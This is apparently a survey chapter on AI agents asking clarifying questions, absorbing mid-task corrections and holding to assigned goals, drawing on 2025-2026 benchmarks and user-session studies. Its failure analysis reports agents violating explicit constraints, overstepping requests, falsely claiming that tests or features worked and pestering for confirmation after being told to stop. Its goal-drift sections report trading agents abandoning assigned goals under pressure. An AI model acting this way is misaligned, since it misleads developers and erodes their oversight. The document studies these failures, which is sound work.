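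The agent should then look for the answer in the material it already has. The shop's records might show that the last price rise applied only to new invoices. Checking them takes none of the owner's time, but they show only what the owner wanted at the time of that price rise.

If the agent can't find the answer in the records, it has to choose what to ask. Suppose it is also unsure whether the delivery charge should come first or last in the list of items. Both are equally likely, and moving the charge would take two minutes. An answer about the order would remove one bit of uncertainty, while an answer about unpaid invoices would remove only 0.72 bits. But guessing the order would waste one minute on average, compared with 12 for the unpaid invoices. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize methods that choose questions only by how much uncertainty the answers would remove, because those methods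 ignore the consequences of a mistake.

Once the owner replies, the agent should record the answer along with what it covers, and replace it if the owner's aim changes.

An answer helps less the later it comes, because the agent may already have built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a detail from 84 task requests and supplied it at different points in the run. For one set of tasks that use online tools, the table shows the share solved in at least one of three attempts.

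| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the expected steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about data keep their value until about halfway through a run. In these figures, though, most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through for both kinds of detail. Each figure is based on at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

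When left to decide for themselves, the models, all from 2025, asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked its first 50% of the way through.

### Clarification in paid software jobs

Newer models also stop asking too soon. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent gets an incomplete request and some files, and can question a simulated client without limit. It then writes the software without further help. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every acceptance test. Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%).

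Li and colleagues tested two of the weaker models under other conditions as well.

| Tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding as well | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The scores without questions are very low partly because the tests depend on exact input and output formats that the request may leave out. But the gap between the last two rows shows how much the agents failed to find out. Across the nine models, agents typically stopped when the client had fully revealed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

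More surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused outdated assumptions with later answers. Stronger models might handle this better, but the comparison did not include any.

An agent can also understand an answer but fail to follow it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that its program should reject malformed data but accept an empty history. It then wrote code that turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty history. Writing a test for each answer would help catch such mistakes.

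### Users who change their minds without saying so

SWE-Clar keeps each client's requirements fixed. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, instead simulate users who explain themselves badly, change their goals without saying so and run out of patience. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, adapts tasks from the WebShop shopping site and from two simulated customer-service desks, one retail and one airline.

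A language model rewrites a clear request so that it contains one of 11 faults, such as a missing detail, a false assumption or a vague phrase. Two models must independently agree on what changed, and a program checks that the change has the expected effect. For example, one request for black jeans with a $20 limit had 14 acceptable purchases. Replacing the limit with a vague reference to the user's budget raised that number to 25.

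The default user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question removes 2 points and each rejected proposal removes 4, while using tools removes none. When too few points remain for another exchange, the agent has to submit its best guess.

The user's aim can also change during the conversation, for example to a different color. The user doesn't announce the change, but answers later questions according to the new aim. An agent's question can prompt a change, but each user has a fixed maximum number of changes, however many questions the agent asks.

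Zhang and colleagues compared seven published clarification methods with three agents of their own, which add one ability at a time:

1. A revisable record lists the requirements that the evidence supports, those still unresolved and those that later evidence has overturned.
2. Verification before commitment checks a proposal against every supported requirement. The agent keeps working if the proposal fails the check, or if an unresolved point could make it wrong.
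3. Learned clarification saves general advice after each task about which questions were useful, and loads it for later tasks. The agent never sees the user's hidden aim or its own score.

The main comparison used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores are averages of three runs, with partial credit possible on WebShop.

| Agent | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
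| Asks freely, with no special method | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Best published method for each set | 56.0% | 70.2% | 59.0% |
| Revisable record | 56.3% | 69.2% | 57.7% |
| Record and verification | 56.9% | 71.6% | 57.5% |
| Record, verification and learned clarification | 58.0% | 71.4% | 59.5% |

On the customer-service tasks, most of the improvement came simply from asking the person questions. The agent with all three abilities beat the best published method by only 0.5 to 2 points, which is about equal to or less than the variation in scores between runs.

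The extra abilities helped mainly when the user's aim changed. With changes switched off, the full agent and the one that asked freely scored almost the same: 86.4% and 86.9% on retail tasks, 62.7% and 62.5% on WebShop, and 63.1% and 62.5% on airline tasks. With changes switched on, the full agent led by three to four points on each. But in 74% of its failed retail runs where the right answer had changed, its final submission would have satisfied the old aim. The default user can change aim only once, usually at the first exchange, so these results are weak evidence about changes late in a long job.

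Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-max. The full agent beat both the silent agent and the one that asked freely in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task set. The exception was GPT-5.5 on WebShop, where the full agent aimed a larger share of its questions at missing requirements but recovered all of those requirements less often, and its score fell from 50.8% to 48.0%.

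Asking helped more as requests contained more faults. When airline requests had four faults each, the silent agent scored 6.8%, the one that asked freely 46.5% and the full agent 51.7%. The user's behavior also affected the score. On retail tasks, the full agent scored 78.3% with a "dependent" user, who volunteers more information, and 42.8% with an "avoidant" one, who declines to answer half the time and has less patience.

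Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent service. In 23.7% of the sessions on which two model judges agreed, what the user asked for differed in some way from what they wanted. All of these sessions contained at least two user messages, so the rate for all requests could be different.

### Deciding when to contact the person again

Sometimes the agent understands the request but can't satisfy it yet. A customer may want a washing machine for under 2,500 yuan when every suitable model costs more. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronosBench, which tests whether an agent can keep track of such a request and contact the user at the right time.

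The agent records what the user wants, any limits and the status of the task, then sets a trigger, such as a price drop. A separate program watches for changes and sends the agent new information. The agent must contact the user if an option now fits, and otherwise stay silent. In the complex cases, the user changes the requirements after the agent's first follow-up. The washing machine customer might raise the budget to 3,000 yuan and ask for a quick-wash setting. The agent must then set a new trigger and wait again.

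| Cases handled correctly | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 94.4% | 85.2% |

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on dialogues about products, jobs and flights, then tested it on cars, houses and tickets. The test had only 54 complex cases, and the trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4 by seven of them. Some of the gain may come from learning the required output format. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46.3% on the complex cases, mainly because of problems with that format. All of these models are now outdated. GPT-4.1 both wrote the training dialogues and played the user in the test, so the trained model may have learned that simulated user's habits.

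### Training agents to ask, and to stop asking

Developers can also train agents to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train a model to clarify incomplete software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that training methods usually assume that taking up the user's time is always equally burdensome, so an agent trained that way may ask too many questions when the user is busy. In household planning tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences without training, while a model trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked.

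Developers can tell an agent how valuable the user's time is. In *LHAW* (2026), instructions described the user either as available for questions or as a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from each question it asked as the stated value of the user's time rose.

Questions that are each worth asking can together be a poor use of the owner's time. Suppose an agent finds ten gaps, each with a 10% chance of causing 60 minutes of rework. Each five-minute question saves six minutes on average, so the rule favors asking all ten. The owner then spends 50 minutes answering to save an expected 60 minutes of rework, and the later answers may be worse. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of clarification by coding agents, penalizes redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

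### Simulated users and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which a language model plays the user, because these are cheap and easy to repeat. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. An agent that asks poor questions may therefore do better in a simulation than with real people. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants scored substantially lower when tested with simulated users trained on real conversations.

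*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On hard tasks, simulated users made agents look worse than they were, and on moderately difficult tasks they made them look better. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to nine points. That is more than twice the full agent's lead over the agent that asked freely on Drift-Bench++'s retail tasks. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

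Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated user gave one agent more favorable feedback than it gave the others. This bias changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four existing sets of checks detected the bias.

Simulated users also tend to know exactly what they want. The client in SWE-Clar has the complete requirements, while a real shop owner may not have thought about unpaid invoices until the agent asks. Drift-Bench++ is more realistic because a question can prompt its users to reconsider. But Zhang and colleagues set the probability of this themselves, at 20% for the default user when a question touches on something that could change, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a question changes a real person's mind.

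## Taking corrections in the middle of a task

An agent can ask a question when it is ready to use the answer, but a correction arrives whenever the person notices a problem, perhaps halfway through an edit or just after the agent has sent an email. The agent then has to change its plan and deal with the work it did under the old one.

### From a message to a new plan

A person's correction reaches the model only when the harness next calls it. The harness can hold the message until the agent's turn ends, add it at the next step, or refuse it if the turn is about to end, so that the person has to send it again. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that holding the message is simple but means the model receives it late. Timing can also cause faults, such as an agent answering a late message twice.

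When a user sends a message while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is working, the agent receives it as soon as the running tool calls finish, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Interrupting the agent discards the rest of its turn, so it may have to work some things out again.

Once the model has the message, the agent has several things to do.

1. Finish or halt the current action. Halting a program that is emailing wrong invoices limits the damage, but halting a half-finished database update may leave the records inconsistent.
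2. Update the goal, while keeping the earlier instructions that still apply.
3. Find the completed work that is now wrong, including anything calculated from it.
4. Undo or repair that work where possible. If an email has gone out, the agent can only send a correction, and it should probably ask first.
5. Revise the remaining steps and go on.

How much work a correction takes depends on the message. Suppose the shop owner asks the agent to add a $5 delivery charge to this month's invoices and keep each invoice to one page. The agent has changed the program, written a test, produced 40 invoices and emailed 10 of them when the owner writes again.

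| Message | Type | Effect on finished work |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the delivery date on them too." | Addition | The charge is still right, but all 40 invoices lack a date |
| "The charge is $6, not $5." | Revision | The program, the test and all 40 invoices are wrong, and 10 customers have a wrong bill |
| "They don't have to fit on one page." | Retraction | Nothing is wrong, but the agent can restore any text it shrank to save space |

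The revision is the easiest part to get wrong. The agent's own test still checks for a $5 charge, so it will fail once the program charges $6. An agent that treats every failed test as a fault in the program could then restore the old charge. Searching the files for "$5" also won't find the totals, which include the old charge without showing it.

### Interrupted web tasks

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested all three types of message with the InterruptBench benchmark, which uses 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a first request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, and a later message that corrected it. The correct answer was therefore the same as in the original task.

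The experimenters let each agent carry out the faulty request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The main measure is

SR(*k*) = (tasks completed within *k* actions of the message) / (all tasks).

After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. The three open-weight models reached 23% to 30%. Most agents that adapted therefore did so within the first ten actions.

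The types differed mainly in how often agents succeeded when they never got the message. Agents that never got a revision almost always failed, because they were pursuing a mistaken request. Agents that never got a retraction succeeded much more often, because an answer that meets an unnecessary condition can still be correct.

Agents that failed to recover wrote more text but took few extra actions. On tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the added detail, the message increased its output by an average of 2,624 tokens, compared with 3,896 tokens in its average uninterrupted run. The increase was 1,128 tokens for Sonnet and 351 for Opus. On tasks they completed either way, Haiku and Sonnet used fewer tokens after the message, and Opus used only 159 more. Long reasoning after a correction may therefore be a sign that the agent is failing to recover.

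In a harder version, the first request had several faults and each message corrected one.

| Tasks completed | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
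| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Success rises from left to right in the table largely because each message supplies something the task requires, so the table does not show that interruptions are good for an agent. Zou and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's success falls after the third message because later updates interfere with earlier ones, but the drop is a difference of only one task.

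An agent can accept a correction without acting on it. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an attraction elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent never changed the starting point on the map, so it reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the map recalculate the route.

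InterruptBench doesn't test the hardest part of the invoice example, a message that makes earlier progress useless. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Newer models and broken work

Later tests include changes that break finished work. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task, saved their state and continued from it twice, once as before and once with a change. The 120 scenarios cover 12 kinds of change. Three concern what the person wants or says: a newly disclosed constraint, a correction and a revised goal. The other nine include a colleague editing the same code and a login session that stops working.

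| Tasks completed | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% |

All 17 systems did worse with the change, but the scoring also became stricter. After a change, an agent had to inspect the current state before its first edit and, in some scenarios, follow recovery steps in a set order. It could fail these checks even if its final code was right, so the drop probably overstates how often the code was wrong.

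Some failures were still real losses. In one scenario, a colleague added a feature to the code that GPT-5.6 Sol was repairing. The agent used the feature at first, then removed it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed because none covered the new feature.

Late changes were harder for the leading models. Huang and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in both continuations, also giving credit if it had finished before the change. This rate was 20 percentage points lower for GPT-6 Astra and 15 points lower for Claude Fable 5.1 when the change came in the last three of nine positions rather than the first three. A few open-weight models did slightly better with late changes.

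Old text in the context may be part of the problem. In another experiment with five systems, the researchers announced the change, let the agent look at the current state and removed the dialogue from before the change. The three steps together raised the rate by 6 to 9 points, but no system exceeded 18%. Removing the old dialogue gave the largest gain in four of the five systems. Raising the token limit from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points, so lack of computation was not the main obstacle. Outside an experiment, removing the dialogue could also remove instructions that still apply.

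People also send corrections between turns, after trying what the agent has built. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 programming tasks, presenting each task in three ways with the same final requirements.

| Tasks completed | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
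| Requirements added in stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| Stages, plus reports of what failed | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Agents did better when the requirements came in stages, although this also gave them more turns to work on the program. Failure reports helped further but increased token use by 47.2%.

When a stage failed, the agent got up to two corrections, after which only 15.4% of failed stages met every requirement so far. In 20.9% of the cases where an agent fixed the reported fault, it left another. Of the requirements that had worked and were checked again, 11.4% later failed. After a correction, an agent should therefore check everything the person has asked for, including the parts that worked before.

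How the agent checks its work also matters. In 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent had not properly tested the feature as a user would use it. Some agents instead tested an internal part of the program, which could pass even when the feature failed.

### How often people push back

In these tests, the experimenters decided when the user would object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains sessions in which real developers decided when to object. The developers chose to publish their logs through a tool called Entire.io. The dataset was first released in April 2026, and the September version has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 software projects.

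| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions rated at least 50 out of 100 for success | 87.5% |
| Agent-written code that reached the developer's saved version | 59.4% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 4.5% |
| Turns after which the user pushed back | 45.7% |
| Turns in which the agent asked for clarification | About 3% |

The last three rows cover only Claude Code, and the clarification rate is much lower than in Anthropic's own usage data. Pushback here means a correction, a rejection or a report that something does not work. A correction can also supply a detail that the user had left out, so the pushback rate is not an error rate. High success ratings are compatible with frequent pushback because many sessions succeeded with the user steering throughout.

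In one session, a developer asked an agent to change a README file, which describes a project to its users. The agent started running installation commands instead. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

People often interrupted the agent after it had finished a plan but before it changed any code. The command that ends Claude Code's planning mode makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should identify when they are about to commit to one approach and show the user the choice. The end of planning is an obvious time to do this, and the user can correct the plan then without having to undo any work.

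Developers discarded most of the code that did not survive, rather than reworking it. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not reappear in any form. The survival rate was only 44.3% in the April release. Better agents may explain some of the rise since then, but the number of projects also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

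The success ratings are less certain than the code measurements because a language model assigned them and the data leave out sessions whose work the developer abandoned entirely. The average rating was 73.2, but if those missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, it would be 58.6. The developers were also early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own project.

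### What people object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the content of such objections in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from coding agents.

To find the breakdowns, GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded every point at which a developer's message showed that the agent had departed from an instruction or intention. Each record had to quote the session. GPT-5.4 then checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records. Two people reviewed 200 of the kept records and accepted 93%. Finally, GPT-5.4 labeled each breakdown with one or more forms and with its cause, damage and resolution.

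| What the agent did | All episodes | In a code editor | In a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
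| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, and one turned a small database change into a full migration. Most constraint violations (73.68%) involved an instruction the agent had clearly received. GPT-5.4 attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, although a chat log may not show when a summary dropped an instruction.

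In 44.10% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intention, the problem began with a request that left something out. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages of results, and the agent built a page that kept loading more results as the user scrolled. The agent could have prevented this by asking one question. In inaccurate reports, the agent typically claimed that a feature, test or upload had worked, and the developer's next message contradicted the claim. Such a report can delay a correction, because the developer has less reason to look for a problem.

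People working in a terminal tend to hand over larger jobs, which may explain why constraint violations were more common there than in the editor. But the terminal and editor sessions also involved different agents and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of job size.

According to GPT-5.4's severity labels, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.50% of episodes, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These labels are weak evidence, since they matched the agreed human labels only 64% of the time. The two human reviewers initially agreed with each other 71% of the time.

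Tang and colleagues could see how the problem was resolved in only 9.33% of episodes. Of those resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, 5.52% came from the developer taking over, and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself. The study counts a mistake only if a developer objected to it, so the 2.99% leaves out mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained and is not their overall rate of self-correction.

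Breakdowns were also more common in sessions that followed a session with a breakdown (51.9%, compared with 33.6% of other sessions). This may be because uncorrected problems carry over, or because some projects are harder for agents.

From February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns per user message fell, but constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Both problems may still have become less common per message, because breakdowns fell overall. The share of constraint violations rose in both editors and terminals. The evidence that the share of inaccurate reports rose is weaker, because the increase was not statistically significant in either setting alone.

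Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obeying a user's constraints or reporting honestly, because code is easier to test. The logs are not enough to confirm this. Changes in the agents, their users and the jobs delegated to them could also have affected the trend.

Developers can also correct an agent by editing the code themselves. *SWE-Touch* (2026) found that 59.0% of the sessions it analyzed from SWE-chat contained code changes by the user. If the developer doesn't mention an edit, it won't show up in a study of chat messages, and the agent may miss it too. *SWE-Touch* also inserted mistaken user edits during runs and found that agents did not reliably reread the changed code. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the conflicting edit was still there at the end.

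### Simulated pushback

Recorded objections would be useful for testing new agents, but replaying them word for word does not work. If the original agent saved its changes too early and the new one waits, the developer's complaint no longer applies. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a simulated user sends the recorded messages only when they fit the situation. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead uses language models to infer what the developer wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. A simulated user then writes new replies to what the new agent does.

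They tested this on 89 recorded sessions. A language model compared each simulated reply with the real one and scored their similarity in content and style from 0 to 100. *SWE-WhatIf* averaged 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row, while the *SWE-Together* simulator averaged 51.3 and 40.4. Both were only moderately close to the real developers, and became less similar as their own replies accumulated.

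Another test looked at pushback directly. Kim and colleagues instructed one agent to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to and another to avoid them. A realistic simulated user should make the second agent's job easier. They scored each run as

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1),

counting only messages after the opening request. If the real developer sent four messages and the simulated one sent nine, the score is half the share of goals met.

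With *SWE-WhatIf* as the simulator, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. A simulator that didn't distinguish between the agents would give about 50%. The three other simulators gave between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could be chance. *SWE-WhatIf* therefore reproduces some real pushback, but it often failed to favor the better-behaved agent.

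The simulators also made different mistakes. In 52.2% of the replays examined, the simulated user in *SWE-WhatIf* asked for work that the real developer had never requested, and in 21.3% it left out a request that still applied. The simulated user in *SWE-Together* was too passive in 96.1% of replays, accepting work or telling the agent to continue where the real developer had stepped in. An agent that ignores constraints could look much better with that user than with a real one.

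Sixteen people who used coding agents read replays of their own sessions, with simulated versions of their replies. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three people said their simulated selves kept insisting on points that they themselves would have let go.

A recording also limits what the simulated user can object to. If a new agent makes a kind of mistake that the original agent never made, the recording may not show how the developer would have reacted, in which case the simulated user ignores the mistake.

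## Holding to a goal over many steps

Goal drift is the movement of an agent's behavior away from its assigned goal during a run, without anyone asking for the change. It is hard to detect because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible.

Several other things can look like goal drift in a log.

| During the invoice job | What it is |
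|---|---|
| The agent gives up its theory about dates and works on postal codes instead | A change of plan, with the same goal |
| The owner asks for a list of affected customers instead of a repair | A change of goal by the person |
| The agent tries to stop the crash and breaks the totals | Incompetence |
| The agent starts tidying old code and, 200 steps later, is no longer working on the crash | Goal drift |

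*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that ordered 120 eggs for the café it managed, although the café had no stove. This was incompetence, since the agent was still trying to supply the café.

When the user changes the goal, the agent should adopt the new one. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) calls such changes "intent drift" and gives an agent credit only if the result meets the user's latest wishes. It compares each case with a version that has the same final goal from the start. Another control adds turns without changing the goal, because a longer conversation might itself lower the score.

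### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by what an agent bought rather than relying on its description of its goal. The agent managed investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt gave it one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received money and news and could buy and sell stocks.

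In the pressure condition, the agent read about rivals' success, received emails from unhappy investors and faced distracting technical questions. Once it strayed, it also saw articles praising its new direction. No message directly ordered it to change its goal.

The goal-switching condition tested whether an agent would come to treat a means to its goal as the goal itself. An agent with the goal of low emissions first had to maximize profits until the firm managed $5 billion, then notice that the firm had reached this target and return to its original goal. In the hardest version, the pressure messages also included arguments for continuing to maximize profits. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

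The four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are now far out of date. Under pressure, their drift from a plainly worded profit goal ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two stronger models drifted most. With an emissions goal, the range was 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other. Pressure was most effective when it appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for example by describing pension funds that needed better returns.

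Even with the stronger prompt, some agents drifted after their goal was switched. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell some it had bought earlier. The agents generally drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so distance from the original instruction could not explain most of the drift. Next, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random strings, which suggests that agents imitate the actions in their own history.

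Arike and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence for pattern-matching is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The test is also limited because an agent that copies nonsense stops trading and gets a high drift score without pursuing the rival goal. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents imitate earlier output in general than that they copy a goal.

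### A score that can return to zero

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models in the same simulation and changed the measure to

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget.

Suppose an agent has 100 to invest and puts 70 into stocks that serve its goal and 30 into stocks that serve the other goal. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30) / 100, or 0.3. If the agent invests everything, the score equals the misaligned share. But an agent that puts 40 into the right stocks and leaves 60 unspent also scores 0.3, so leaving money unspent and pursuing the wrong goal can produce the same score.

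The score depends only on how the agent's money is invested at that step, so an agent that strays and then corrects itself can return to zero. In the 2025 measure, early purchases continued to count against the agent.

### Taking over another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and five newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two with and without extended reasoning. Under direct pressure to give up profits for lower emissions, all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 steps.

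The experimenters then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, and made them continue it for 10 more steps under the same pressure. Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning adopted the drift and generally increased it. Gemini and Claude with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

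In the goal-switching test, the temporary goal was low emissions and the final goal was profit. The newer models consistently detected the end of the first phase. Most then drifted little, but Qwen3 and both versions of Claude still drifted considerably after a 32-step first phase. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after a 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten steps. After a 16-step phase, Gemini with reasoning also did. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the stock-trading tests.

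Many models failed by investing each new budget in profitable stocks without selling the low-emission stocks already in the portfolio, even though the prompt told them to use all their funds. In one run, Qwen3 described two of these holdings as "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had received "no explicit sell orders".

An agent that doesn't sell its old stocks can have a high drift score for a long time, even if it buys the right new ones. Suppose the old stocks are worth 100 and the agent invests 10 correctly each quarter. After ten quarters, it holds 100 in old stocks and 100 in new ones, so it still scores 0.5.

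The same arithmetic applies to the finding that longer first phases lead to more drift. With equal budgets and steady prices, an agent that never sells would score 0.62 ten steps after a 16-step first phase and 0.76 ten steps after a 32-step one. Part of the difference may therefore come from the larger stock of old investments rather than from a change in how well the agent follows its goal.

Menon and colleagues also ran a goal-reversal test to see whether a model would abandon its earlier course. Each model pursued profits for 15 steps. Then the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3 and Claude without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits. Claude with reasoning usually switched. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It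 had followed its earlier instructions, but those were no longer in its context.

The evidence is thin. Each stock-trading experiment used ten random seeds, which determined the available stocks and the pressure messages, and results often varied widely between runs. All the handoffs in the pressure test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the record of a different run that drifted might have had a different effect.

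A second simulation, set in an emergency room, used only five seeds. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths, news reports and legal warnings pushed it to treat the sickest first. Drift was the number of patients placed in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but Qwen3 did not, and Gemini without reasoning did not recover after a goal switch. Under direct pressure, Gemini without reasoning and Claude with reasoning drifted more than the other new models, although both had resisted direct pressure in the stock-trading simulation.

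Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. An agent can also reorder the queue every hour, so it has no old purchases to undo. The models may also have preferred one of the goals. In this simulation, drifting means giving priority to the sickest patients, which many people would consider the better policy. A low drift score shows that the agent obeyed its assigned goal, whether or not that goal was good.

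### Imitation, ambiguity and conflicting instructions

Imitation best explains the stock-trading results, because several models resisted direct arguments for the wrong goal but adopted it when given a record of earlier actions. It cannot fully explain them, since GPT-5.1 received the same record and recovered.

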